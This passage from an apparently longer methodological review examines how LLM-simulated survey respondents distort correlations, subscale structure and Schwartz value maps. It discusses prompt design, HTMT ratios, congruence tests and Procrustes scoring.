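To test whether the earlier answers themselves alter the correlations, Robinson wrote those answers instead of letting the model generate them. The prompt contained ten identical profiles and two answers for each of the first nine respondents. The model supplied only the tenth respondent's answers.

In the NHANES version, the nine respondents had body mass indexes from 20 to 36, in steps of 2, and sat for between 120 and 600 minutes a day. In one condition, people with a higher index sat for longer. In another, Robinson used the same numbers but paired the highest index with the fewest minutes. He did the same in the European version with ratings from 1 to 9 for trust in parliament and in the judiciary. Robinson repeated each condition many times, varying the order of the nine respondents, and correlated the model's two answers for the tenth.

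| Correlation between the tenth respondent's answers | Earlier answers paired positively | Earlier answers paired negatively |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, body mass index and sitting | 0.963 | -0.670 |
| Qwen, trust in parliament and judiciary | 0.985 | -0.647 |
| Llama, body mass index and sitting | 0.837 | -0.329 |
| Llama, trust in parliament and judiciary | 0.725 | 0.041 |

The correlation reversed sign in three of the four cases and fell to nearly zero in the fourth. Since the profiles and the numbers were the same in both conditions, only how they were combined can explain the change. This is strong evidence that earlier answers can cause later correlations. It doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary use, because the supplied answers were perfectly correlated, which real or generated answers almost never are.

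In a more natural test, Robinson let the models generate the earlier respondents' answers, then generated each target respondent twice from the same prompt, once with those answers available to the model and once with them hidden.

| Mean absolute error in correlations | Earlier answers visible | Earlier answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, health survey, second respondent | 0.324 | 0.213 |
| Qwen, health survey, fifth respondent | 0.374 | 0.210 |
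| Qwen, health survey, tenth respondent | 0.367 | 0.197 |
| Llama, health survey, tenth respondent | 0.577 | 0.300 |
| Qwen, income and work, tenth respondent | 0.166 | 0.103 |

Hiding earlier respondents' answers reduced the error everywhere, even for the second respondent, who had only one person before them. One person's answers don't contain a correlation, so the model can't simply be copying a correlation among earlier respondents. It may be continuing each column of numbers separately, but the experiments don't establish the mechanism.

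The marginal distributions became less accurate on average in every setting. In the health survey, their error rose by 8% to 11% for Qwen and by about 38% for Llama. The earlier answers seem to help a model use the whole range of a scale, but also to make its answers fit together too neatly.

The table also overstates how much Llama's correlations improved. Their error seems to have fallen largely because the correlations became weaker overall, and the pattern score fell slightly, from 0.749 to 0.723. For Qwen's tenth respondent, the pattern score rose from 0.848 to 0.894, so the structure of the correlations improved too.

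Including other people's profiles in the prompt may increase the error even without their answers. In a follow-up with Qwen, the error was 0.198 when the prompt contained only the target's profile and 0.247 when it contained ten profiles and the model answered for the target first.

### How much depends on the researcher's choices

The way the questions are asked is one of many choices that can change a simulated correlation. Cummins measured the combined effect of these choices by simulating the same 85 people in 252 ways. These combined nine models with different settings for randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of asking the questions: all eight items at once, one scale at a time or one item at a time.

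Among people, the correlation between belief in a just world and racial preference was 0.26. In the 232 configurations that produced a usable correlation, it ranged from -0.40 to 0.78. The average was 0.21, but a researcher normally runs only one configuration. Small changes could alter the conclusion. Raising only the temperature of the most accurate configuration, from 1 to 1.5, changed the correlation from 0.24 to -0.18.

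Chance explains some, but not most, of this spread. With 85 respondents, chance alone would give a correlation near zero a standard deviation of about 0.11. Among the configurations at temperature zero, where repeated requests should give nearly the same answers, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37.

The way the questions were asked had no clear average effect on how close the simulated correlation was to the human one (p = 0.236). This doesn't contradict Robinson, who varied the number of respondents per request rather than the number of questions. The test would miss an effect that made some models more accurate and others less accurate. The amount of demographic detail did have a clear effect.

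When Cummins compared the configurations with random halves of the human sample, the most successful one asked about each scale in a separate request and gave no demographic information. No persona or shared prompt connected a simulated respondent's answers on the two scales, so the expected correlation was zero. Any correlation it produced came from chance, and with 252 configurations, some were bound to be close to the human value.

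Choosing the best configuration on part of the data doesn't reliably solve this problem. Cummins picked the configuration whose correlation came closest to the human one in half of the human sample, 0.169 compared with 0.165. In the other half, its correlation was -0.02, compared with 0.357 among people. The same approach worked much better in the reanalysis of *Out of One, Many*, which used 500 people and many associations. Agreement there fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

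A configuration's success in one study also doesn't reliably predict its success in another. GPT-3.5 with full demographic details and a temperature of 1.5 was among the best configurations in the reanalysis, but it was worse than most at reproducing the correlation between the two scales.

### What a study has to disclose

A simulated correlation is hard to interpret without knowing what could have produced it. A reader needs at least the following:

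- the number of questions and respondents in each request, and their order
- which earlier answers the model could use, including any real answers given as examples
- the full content of the personas, and how many respondents shared each one
- the exact model and its settings
- the number of invalid replies, and whether one invalid answer removed a single respondent or a whole batch
- the other configurations that the researchers tried, with their results

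The first three items determine which explanations of a correlation are possible. If each question was sent in a separate request, a strong correlation must come from the personas or from chance. If the model answered for 50 respondents in one reply, the correlation may come from the answers of the first respondent in that reply.

The last item matters because a researcher who tries enough configurations will find one that matches the human data. Cummins recommends choosing the human benchmark and the measure of success in advance, and publishing the results of all plausible configurations together.

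Reporting the request design doesn't show how much it affected the result. Researchers can check this by generating some of the same respondents again, one per request, and comparing the correlations. Robinson proposes the standard behind this check, which is that if respondents are supposed to be independent given their profiles, dividing them differently between requests should not materially change the results. Each version needs several runs, because two runs of the same procedure will also differ by chance.

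## Do subscales stay distinct in simulated answers?

In most simulated populations, as among people, items from the same subscale correlate more strongly with each other than with other items. But items from neighbouring subscales often correlate almost as strongly, so the scores for those subscales contain nearly the same information.

### How excess correlation merges subscales

Take an invented questionnaire with two dimensions, two subscales in each dimension and three items in each subscale.

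| Correlation between two items | People | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Same subscale (w) | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Same dimension, different subscales (b) | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Different dimensions | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The correlations rank in the same order in both populations. But the weakest is 0.40 higher in the simulation and the strongest only 0.25 higher, so the gap between w and b shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. Real models made this kind of error in Robinson's panel, where they exaggerated weak correlations more than strong ones.

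The effect is larger for subscale scores, which researchers use more often than single items. Suppose every item has a variance of 1 and a score is the sum of three answers. The variance of the score is then 3 + 6w. Two subscales of the same dimension have nine pairs of items between them, so the covariance of their scores is 9b. The correlation between the scores is:

r = 9b / (3 + 6w) = 3b / (1 + 2w)

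Two subscales of the same dimension correlate at 0.75 / 1.90 = 0.39 among people and 1.86 / 2.40 = 0.78 in the simulation. One score therefore accounts for 16% of the variance in the other among people and 60% in the simulation. Even scores from different dimensions correlate at 0.63 in the simulation, which is higher than the 0.39 between subscales of the same dimension among people.

Some of this increase occurs because the simulated scores contain less random error, and less noisy scores correlate more strongly. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) removes that effect by dividing the average correlation between the items of two subscales by the average correlation within them. Here the ratio is b/w. It estimates how strongly the subscales would correlate without random error, so a value of 1 means that they measure the same thing. By convention, two subscales are distinct if the ratio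 is below 0.85. In the example, it rises from 0.56 to 0.89.

Cronbach's alpha would not reveal the problem, because it does not measure correlations between subscales. It is 0.71 for the human answers and 0.88 for the simulated ones, so by that measure the simulated subscales are better.

Correlations can grow stronger without merging subscales. If a model multiplied every human correlation by 1.5, w would be 0.675 and b 0.375, and the ratio b / w would still be 0.56. If it instead added 0.25 to every correlation, the gap between w and b would stay at 0.20, but the ratio would rise to 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71.

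### Overlap in the Lithuanian questionnaire

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated these statistics for the 37 models that answered a work questionnaire as 100 real employees. The questionnaire combines four instruments with three subscales each. The work performance instrument, for example, has separate subscales for completing one's own tasks, contributing to the workplace in other ways, and counterproductive behaviour. Each instrument has three pairs of subscales, which makes 12 pairs in total.

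For every model, items correlated most within a subscale, less between subscales of the same instrument, and least between instruments. But the subscales overlapped much more in the models' answers than in people's. The HTMT ratio was above 0.85 for 4 of the 12 pairs of subscales (33%) among people, and for an average of 67% of the pairs whose ratio could be calculated among the models.

Mistral Large 3 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast exceeded the threshold on 11 of the 12 pairs, while Qwen3.5 397B exceeded it on four, the same number as in the human answers. Since some of these subscales were barely distinct even in the human answers, a simulation that exceeds the threshold on a few pairs may be realistic.

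Counting pairs is a crude measure, because a ratio that rises from 0.84 to 0.86 counts as much as one that rises from 0.50 to 1. Explained common variance doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the proportion of the items' shared variance that comes from one general factor underlying all of them. In the invented questionnaire, it would be 0.10 / 0.45 = 22% among people and 0.50 / 0.70 = 71% in the simulation.

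In the Lithuanian data, the general factor was larger in the simulated answers on all four instruments:

- from 45% among people to 58% in the average model for work performance
- from 62% to 71% for engagement with organisational change
- from 67% to 76% for attitudes to change
- an increase of 10 percentage points for work engagement

These increases are much smaller than in the invented example, but all go in the same direction. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė interpret them as a shift towards a single evaluative dimension, on which an employee is good or bad at everything.

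Alpha would again have looked reassuring, because it was higher than the human value in 79% of model-subscale combinations, typically by 0.05.

Petrov and colleagues found the same contrast in an older personality study. With generic personas, GPT-4 reached an alpha of at least 0.70 on all 13 subscales, but the Big Five traits correlated with each other much more strongly than they do in human answers. A researcher who checked only alpha would have missed these inflated correlations.

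With demographic personas, the traits overlapped even though the alphas were poor. When Petrov and colleagues fitted a model with five separate traits to GPT-4's answers, the estimation failed, probably because the estimated covariances between the traits were too high. Traits can therefore overlap even when the items correlate only weakly. For example, if items correlate at 0.10 within a trait and at 0.09 between traits, the HTMT ratio is still 0.90.

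### Do the factors match by chance?

A ratio or a general factor shows how much the subscales overlap, but not whether the items form the same groups as in human answers. Factor analysis can show this by describing the answers with a few underlying variables, called factors. An item's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related. If the simulated answers have the same structure as the human ones, each simulated factor should have high loadings on the same items as the corresponding human factor.

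Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings a of a human factor with the loadings b of a simulated one:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

A value of 1 means the loadings are proportional. By convention, values of at least 0.85 indicate a fair match, and values of at least 0.95 indicate that the factors are essentially identical.

Unlike a Pearson correlation, the congruence coefficient does not subtract the means, so two factors can score high just because all their loadings are positive. Suppose a human factor has loadings of 0.8 on three items and 0.3 on three others, and the simulated factor has them the other way round. The Pearson correlation between the loadings is -1, but the congruence coefficient is 1.44 / 2.19 = 0.66. The usual procedure raises the score further because it searches for the simulated factor that best matches each human one.

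Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore tested how high the coefficient would be by chance. For each model and instrument, they extracted three factors, matched them to the three human factors and averaged the coefficients. They then shuffled the item labels of the simulated loadings 500 times, so that a loading for one item might be compared with the human loading for another, and repeated the matching after each shuffle. They counted a model's structure as better than chance if no more than 24 of the 500 shuffled versions matched the human factors at least as well.

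| Instrument | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |

The evidence that subscales stay distinct is strongest for work performance. The factor analysis failed to produce a valid solution for seven models, but the other 30 all kept items in their subscales clearly better than chance. The general factor can still grow on the same instrument, as it did here, because items can stay grouped by subscale while the subscales become more correlated with each other.

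Work engagement had the highest average congruence, but ten of the 37 models scored within the range expected by chance. One of these ten, Nemotron 3 Super, had a coefficient of 0.856, which would count as a fair match under the usual convention.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance level to the work engagement instrument's 17 items and three factors. That can't be the main reason, because the work performance instrument has 18 items and three factors, and its chance level is less than half as high. A more likely reason is that nearly all work engagement items correlate positively with each other, so most loadings are positive and shuffling them changes little. The performance instrument also contains items about counterproductive behaviour, which should have quite different loadings from the rest.

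A result within the range of chance doesn't prove that a model lost the human structure. If shuffled loadings already score 0.76, even a fairly good match is hard to distinguish from chance. But the test can still detect a match with 100 respondents. In *Probable but Not Valid*, the real answers of the same 100 employees beat chance on all four instruments, though they had some advantage because those employees were part of the human comparison sample. A Gaussian copula fitted only to other employees beat chance on three instruments, as did the median generative model.

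Models that do well on broader measures can still fail this test. MiniMax M3 had the highest overall similarity to the human data in the audit. But on engagement with change, about 94% of the shuffled versions of its loadings matched the human factors at least as well as the real loadings did.

### A human correlation level with the wrong structure

*Probable but Not Valid* also measured the gap between correlations within subscales and correlations between subscales of the same instrument. The table shows this gap, averaged over the four instruments, for selected models.

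| | Average correlation, all items | Within minus between subscales | Median congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 263 people | 0.22 | 0.16 | |
| The same 100 people | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Median of 47 generative models | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna, generative | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision model | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Kev 4B, decision model | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
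| Solar Decide Flash, decision model | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The median generative model has almost exactly the human gap. This is consistent with the HTMT results, because if all correlations rise by a similar amount, the gap stays the same and the ratio increases, as in the invented example with 0.25 added to every correlation. The subscales are as far apart in absolute terms as among people, but their scores overlap because the subscales make up a smaller part of what the items have in common.

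Most of the decision models, which return a probability for every answer option instead of text, had the opposite problem. Their correlations were closer to the human level, but in 13 of the 14 models, the gap between correlations within a subscale and correlations across subscales was smaller than among people. In two models the gap was only 0.02, so an item about vigour at work correlated hardly more with other vigour items than with items about absorption.

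This may be because each profile seems to have raised or lowered nearly all of an employee's answers together, with little effect specific to a subscale. *Probable but Not Valid* used the answer probabilities to calculate an expected score for each item before rounding it to an answer. The first principal component of these scores explained 52% to 85% of their variance. The corresponding figure for the real answers of the same 100 people was 33%, but expected scores contain no random variation, so the small gaps between subscales are better evidence than this comparison.

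GPT-6 Luna is available as both a generative model and a decision model, and the average correlation was nearly the same in both. The generative model's gap was 0.16, the same as in the human data, but the decision model's was only 0.04. The generative model wrote all 68 answers in one reply and could use its earlier answers, while the decision model returned separate probabilities for each item. Access to earlier answers may therefore help a model keep subscales distinct, as well as making correlations too strong. But this is only one comparison, the requests also differed in language and format, and the two services may not have run the same underlying model.

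Matching the human gap is not enough either. GPT-5.4 mini's correlation level and gap were both close to the human ones, but its median congruence was only 0.69 and was better than chance on just two instruments. Its items formed groups that differed somewhat from those found among people.

### Missing secondary dimensions

Subscales are one example of a secondary dimension, meaning a way in which people differ after accounting for the main one. A general dimension that is too strong leaves less variance for the others. In the invented questionnaire with 12 items, the total variance is 12, and principal component analysis divides it as follows:

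| What the component captures | People | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| General level of all 12 items | 3.25 | 7.26 |
| Difference between the two dimensions | 2.05 | 1.26 |
| Difference between sister subscales (two components) | 1.15 each | 0.54 each |
| Differences between items of the same subscale (eight components) | 0.55 each | 0.30 each |

The general component accounts for 27% of the variance among people and about 60% in the simulation. A common rule of thumb is to keep only components with a variance above 1, the variance of a single item. A researcher who followed it would keep four components in the human data, enough to separate the two dimensions and all four subscales. In the simulated data, they would keep only two and conclude that the subscales did not exist, even though the correlations are still in the correct order.

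Barrie and Cerina found the same loss of secondary dimensions when they compared simulated answers with the General Social Survey. They measured the simulated answers along the dimensions of the human ones, which makes their result stronger evidence than a large first component alone. If they had extracted the dimensions separately from each population, the main dimension of the simulated answers might have concerned something quite different from the human one. Their method could miss secondary dimensions that exist only in the simulated answers, but it can establish that the ways in which people differ beyond the main dimension are largely absent from those answers.

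In political surveys, this would mean too few simulated respondents with mixed opinions. Someone who supports more redistribution and opposes abortion may be near the middle of a general left-right dimension. Only a secondary dimension distinguishes that person from someone with moderate views on both issues.

The drop in effective dimensions that Suchecki and Florès found also fits this pattern, but a count can't show which dimensions disappeared.

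### Two untested explanations

After reading some of the models' answers, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė propose two hypotheses for why the subscales overlap. In the first, which they call persona collapse, a model reduces a detailed profile to one general impression, such as "hardworking", and applies it to every item with similar wording. The model would then treat completing one's own tasks and helping the workplace in other ways as the same trait. In the second, the model reuses an early answer across subscales.

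In their repeated test with 31 models, items worded in opposite directions correlated negatively for every model, with an average correlation of -0.52, so the models did not simply repeat the same number regardless of what an item meant. They could still have reused one number for positive statements and another for negative ones.

Subscales can evidently merge even when a model has no earlier answers to copy. Decision models don't write a sequence of answers, and when one of them, Tev1 4B, received the questionnaire in three parts instead of one, 98% of its rounded answers stayed the same. Yet its correlations within and between subscales differed by only 0.02. Subscales may merge for a different reason in generative models.

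Persona collapse has somewhat more support. In the repeated test, 30 simulated employees responded to the statement "I don't like changes" 20 times with each model. On average, their answers correlated at -0.72 with one field in the profile, the employee's rating of how personally relevant recent changes at work had been, compared with -0.14 among real employees. The simulated answers barely correlated with those of the matching people (0.05). If this field had a similar influence on every item about change, it would make the subscales for thoughts, feelings and behaviour correlate with one another, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reported this analysis for only one item.

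Suchecki and Florès found a similar dependence on the persona when they asked each question in a separate request, so earlier answers could not have been the cause. Answers varied little when they repeated a question for the same persona. The variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the persona left unexplained. Random variation would not have separated the subscales, because it affects each item independently. The subscales would separate only if simulated people with the same general attitude differed consistently on some of them, for example if one were energetic but easily distracted and another were absorbed in the work but tired.

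## Do simulated populations reproduce narrow values nested under broad ones?

Some simulated populations reproduce the broad layout of human values, in which certain values go together and others conflict. They do so most reliably when the researcher tells the model which value each simulated person cares about. Researchers don't yet know whether these populations also keep narrow values distinct within the broad ones. Most studies compare simplified maps of the correlations, and a population can score well in that comparison even if its answers show no differences between related values.

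### Nineteen values in a circle

Schwartz's theory, first published in 1992, treats values as abstract goals, such as safety, pleasure or the welfare of others, that guide people's choices. The original theory has ten values. A refined version from 2012 divides some of them and has 19, most of which fall under one of four higher-order values.

| Higher-order value | Narrow values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation |
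| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power through resources |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity to other people's wishes |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (caring, dependability), universalism (concern for others, nature, tolerance) |
| On a border between two | Hedonism, face (protecting one's public image), humility |

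Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence, so the theory has two opposed axes.

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who finds it important to have a good time, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. The answers should therefore group into narrow values, and the narrow values into higher-order ones.

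Schwartz also makes a separate claim, that the values form a circle. On a circle, the correlation between two values falls gradually as the distance between them grows, regardless of which broad values they belong to. If narrow values are also nested, two that belong to the same broad value should correlate more strongly than their distance alone would predict. For example, self-direction of action and stimulation, which both belong to openness to change, should correlate more strongly than self-direction of thought and tolerance, which belong to different broad values, even though both pairs are equally close on the circle.

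Human data support the circle very well. Researchers have found roughly the expected order in hundreds of samples, including the largest test of the revised questionnaire, with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. That test also measured most of the 19 values reliably in most groups, which supports grouping items into narrow values. The evidence for higher-order values as separate groups is weaker, because their borders are partly a convention. *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models* (Hyland, Newsham and Prince, 2026), for example, counts hedonism under self-enhancement in one paragraph and under openness to change in the next.

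### From correlations to a map

A correlation matrix for 19 values has 171 separate correlations. Researchers usually turn them into a map on which values that go together lie close to each other, using a method called multidimensional scaling. They then compare the simulated map with the human one by Procrustes alignment. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Average each respondent's answers to the items for each value, and correlate the resulting scores across respondents.
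2. Convert each correlation into a distance. A common formula is d = √(2(1 − r)), which gives 0 for a correlation of 1, 1.41 for a correlation of 0 and 2 for a correlation of -1.
3. Place one point per value on a flat surface so that the distances between points match the calculated distances as closely as possible. An exact match is rarely possible in two dimensions.
4. Move the simulated and human maps to the same centre and scale them to the same overall size. Then rotate or flip the simulated map until its points are as close as possible to the human ones.
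5. Square the remaining distance between the two points for each value, and add up the squares.

If both maps have a total size of 1, the resulting error is between 0 (the same shape) and 1. Two unrelated maps don't usually reach 1, because rotation always finds some accidental agreement. For n randomly scattered points, the expected error is approximately:

1 − 3 / (2(n − 1))

That is 0.92 for 19 values and 0.83 for ten.

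### Five ways to prompt for values

Rozen, Elidan and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, ran the first major test of this structure, using GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The final version, *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025), covers six models and compares them with the 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Each model answered all 57 items in one request, 300 times for each of five prompts:

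- the basic prompt, with only the instructions for the questionnaire
- names, which added a title and a surname
- demographic personas, with a random age, gender, occupation and hobby
- generated personas, which the model had written itself in two or three sentences
- value anchors, which told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as protecting nature from pollution

The table gives the error of each simulated map at a temperature of 0.7.

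| | Basic | Names | Demographic | Generated persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

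The basic prompt failed, with GPT-4's error at temperature zero being 0.92, the same as for randomly scattered points. This is probably because nothing in the prompt distinguished one simulated person from another. In the 2024 version, Rozen and colleagues found that Gemini Pro at temperature zero answered 88% of the items identically in every run.

Newer models' answers also vary little. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 106 models with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey participants on Schwartz's ten original values. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of the people in any country.

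Value anchoring had errors between 0.10 and 0.23 across all models and both temperatures. It was the best or joint best method in every row of the table except the last, where demographic personas did slightly better. Demographic personas, which don't directly describe values, produced fairly accurate maps with the two Gemma models and the larger Llama model, but results with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were not far from chance.

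Researchers who look only at averages can easily miss these failures. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro mostly ranked the 19 values by importance much as people do, with rank correlations above 0.77 for nearly every prompt except the basic one. Like people, they tended to put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. With demographic personas, they ranked the values this way but got the relations between values badly wrong.

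### Do the items of one value go together?

At the lowest level of nesting, the three items for each narrow value should correlate with each other. A map of value scores can't show whether they do, because each score is an average of the items. The 2024 version measured this with Cronbach's alpha, but the final version leaves the analysis out.

Psychologists commonly accept an alpha of 0.60 for this questionnaire, which requires an average correlation of about 0.33 between the three items that measure each value. At temperature zero, Gemini Pro exceeded 0.60 with every prompt that included a persona. GPT-4 averaged 0.54 with demographic personas and 0.45 with names, which implies average correlations of about 0.28 and 0.21. These figures need some caution because the formula printed in the paper sums over the 19 values instead of the three items for one value.

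Simulated answers can reach an acceptable alpha without different personas. Hyland and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same 57 items and the same generic instructions 300 times, changing only how they presented the items.

| Procedure | Values with an alpha of at least 0.60, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| One item per request | 0 |
| All items in one request | 16 |
| All items in one request, random order | 13 |
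| One conversation, item by item | 15 |
| One conversation, random order | 15 |

When each item was sent in a separate request, the highest alpha was 0.13. The instructions were identical in all runs, so the consistency in the other four procedures must have come from having other items or the model's own earlier answers in its context.

Hyland and colleagues suggest that random order lowers alpha because it separates related items. This explanation is doubtful for the standard questionnaire, which already separates them. For example, the items on power over people are numbers 6, 29 and 41, according to Rozen and colleagues. The order might matter for another reason, such as which items come first.

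The effect also depends on the model. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 answered all the items in one request, but its average alpha with the basic prompt was 0.14 at temperature 0 and 0.00 at temperature 0.7.

In any case, alpha doesn't measure how strongly items from different values correlate, and neither study reports this separately.

### Mixing value personas into a population

About 53% of people have no single dominant value, according to a 2020 study cited in *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026). A sample in which every person strongly emphasises one value is therefore unrealistic, so Yehudai and colleagues tested different ways of combining value personas into a population.

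The researchers used an older, 40-item version of the questionnaire that measures Schwartz's ten original values. For each value, they wrote a persona prompt that named the value and described it in a sentence. The power persona, for instance, values social status, prestige and control over people and resources. Seven models answered each prompt 100 times, and the researchers combined the answers into five population mixes.

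They scored each population by subtracting the Procrustes error from 1, which is shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Population mix | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the ten personas | 79.4 | 73.6 to 84.4 |
| Shares found among people with a dominant value | 80.9 | 75.2 to 88.4 |
| Human shares, with the other 53% divided equally among the ten personas | 81.8 | 75.7 to 87.3 |
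| Human shares, with the other 53% answered by the model without a persona | 82.8 | 76.8 to 88.4 |
| More weight for personas whose answers matched the human structure better | 78.8 | 71.1 to 86.6 |

All the scores are far above the roughly 17 expected from random maps. They are in about the same range as those for value anchoring in the earlier study, where the errors correspond to scores of 77 to 90. Larger and newer models were not consistently better. For example, Mixtral-8x7B scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B with every mix.

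The fourth mix was the best for six of the seven models, so it probably helps to include people without a dominant value. But the average scores differ by only four points, even though everybody in one population has a strong priority and more than half of the people in another have none. The score seems to depend mostly on how each model answers as the ten personas, and much less on who is in the population.

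### What a good map can hide

The alignment step makes both maps the same size, which can hide excess correlation. Suppose a model reproduces human values correctly but also gives each simulated respondent a general tendency to rate everything as more or less important, and this tendency makes up half the variance of each score. Every human correlation r then becomes 0.5 + 0.5r.

| Relation between two values | Human correlation | Human distance | Simulated correlation | Simulated distance |
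|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Conflicting | -0.4 | 1.67 | 0.3 | 1.18 |

In the simulated population, even conflicting values correlate positively. But every distance on the simulated map is 0.71 times the corresponding human distance, so the two maps have the same shape. After rescaling, the error is 0 and the score is 100.

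Yehudai and colleagues state that they rescaled the maps. Rozen and colleagues mention only moving and rotating them, but seem to have rescaled them too. For the value anchors, they report correlations with the human structure of 0.87 to 0.95 and errors of 0.10 to 0.23, which match the standard relation for rescaled maps, where the correlation is √(1 − error).

Value researchers also have a good reason to remove a general tendency from human answers. Some people rate nearly everything as important, while others rarely go above the middle of the scale, but Schwartz is interested in how important each value is to a person relative to their other values. Researchers therefore often centre the answers by subtracting each person's mean. Someone who rates four values 5, 5, 6 and 4 has a mean of 5 and centred scores of 0, 0, 1 and -1.

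Centring removes any part of the answers that affects all of a person's scores equally. In the example, it would remove the model's general tendency completely and make the simulated correlations identical to the human ones. It also fixes the average correlation in advance. Every person's k centred scores add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. If all the scores have the same variance, s², and an average correlation of r̄, then:

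ks² + k(k − 1)r̄s² = 0, so r̄ = −1 / (k − 1)

If a researcher centres the answers, the average correlation between values has to be -0.06 for 19 values, -0.11 for ten and -0.33 for four, so the researcher can't use it to tell whether simulated values correlate too strongly. Centring can also make values appear to conflict when they don't. If a model answered at random and a researcher centred the scores for the four higher-order values, openness to change and conservation would correlate at about -0.33.

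Some kinds of excess correlation are still visible after centring. With four higher-order values, opposites might correlate at -0.5 and neighbours at -0.25, or opposites at -0.9 and neighbours at -0.05. The correlations average -0.33 in both cases, but opposites conflict much more strongly in the second. The average absolute correlation is also 0.33 in both cases, so researchers have to compare opposites and neighbours separately to see the difference.

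None of these studies clearly centred the answers before correlating them. Both versions of the study by Rozen and colleagues describe centring for the ranking of values, but not for the correlations. Yehudai and colleagues don't mention centring. Hyland and colleagues centred scores when they compared the average answers of personas with those of people, but don't mention centring for their correlation matrix. If the answers were not centred, the original correlations would still show any general tendency, but the rescaled map scores would not.

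A good map score is also compatible with a complete loss of nesting. Imagine twelve values spaced evenly around a circle, 30° apart, with three in each higher-order value. Now suppose that a model treats the three as the same thing, so that they correlate perfectly and lie on a single point where the middle one should be. The outer two values of each group are then 30° away from their correct position, and the middle one is correct. The agreement between the maps is the average cosine of these angles:

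(0.87 + 1 + 0.87) / 3 = 0.91

The error is 1 − 0.91² = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of 83. A simulated population with only four values instead of twelve would score about as well as the populations that Yehudai and colleagues built and many of the value-anchored ones. The scores therefore don't show whether their models merged the narrow values.

### The circularity objection

Value anchoring and value personas may seem circular, because the researcher tells the model that one simulated person values power and another values benevolence, then measures how much they value power and benevolence. Some of the wording also overlaps. In the study by Yehudai and colleagues, the benevolence persona cares about the welfare of people it is often in contact with, and one of the questionnaire's benevolence items is about taking care of people one is close to.

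But the instructions alone don't produce a circle. Suppose a model raised its answers only for the value named in the prompt and left the other nine unchanged. In a population with equal shares of ten personas and no random variation, every pair of values would correlate at -0.11. All ten values would be equally far apart, so none would be neighbours or opposites.

The circle must come from how the model changes its answers about values the researcher didn't name. Rozen and colleagues found that the anchored value had the highest score, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and scores kept falling with distance from it. For five of the six models, the scores roughly followed a sine wave.

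Such a wave is enough to create an almost perfect circle. If a value's score is the cosine of its angle from the anchor, and the anchors are spaced evenly around the circle, two values separated by an angle θ have a correlation of:

r = cos θ

With 19 values, neighbours are about 19° apart and would correlate at 0.95, while opposites would correlate at almost -1. Random variation in the answers would weaken all these correlations, but a population of 19 stock characters could still have an excellent map with neighbouring values barely distinct.

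The most favourable reading of these results is that models have learned which values conflict. When Hyland and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be the opposite of benevolent, it answered much like the persona that values power, although the prompt didn't mention power. Personas that rejected stimulation or self-direction answered much like personas that valued conformity and tradition. Across all 6,300 runs with 21 personas, compatible values correlated positively and opposed ones negatively, as the theory predicts.

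Yehudai and colleagues also tested behaviour that their prompts did not describe. They gave the models questionnaires about everyday behaviour, personality, helping others and donations, then compared the correlations between values and behaviours with those from human studies. For Qwen3-235B, the pattern score was 0.79 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality and 0.50 for the choice of charitable causes. A model that merely repeated the description of a value would probably do much worse. But these scores also ignore the strength of the correlations, and Llama-3-8B scored only -0.04 for helping others.

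The descriptions in the prompts still matter. When Yehudai and colleagues named a value without describing it, the expected conflicts appeared less consistently. Replacing the description with a completed values questionnaire lowered the average score for behaviour from 0.59 to 0.42, mostly because three of the seven models did very badly. GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher with the questionnaire (0.68 compared with 0.66), so at least one model could infer a person's likely behaviour from their answers about values.

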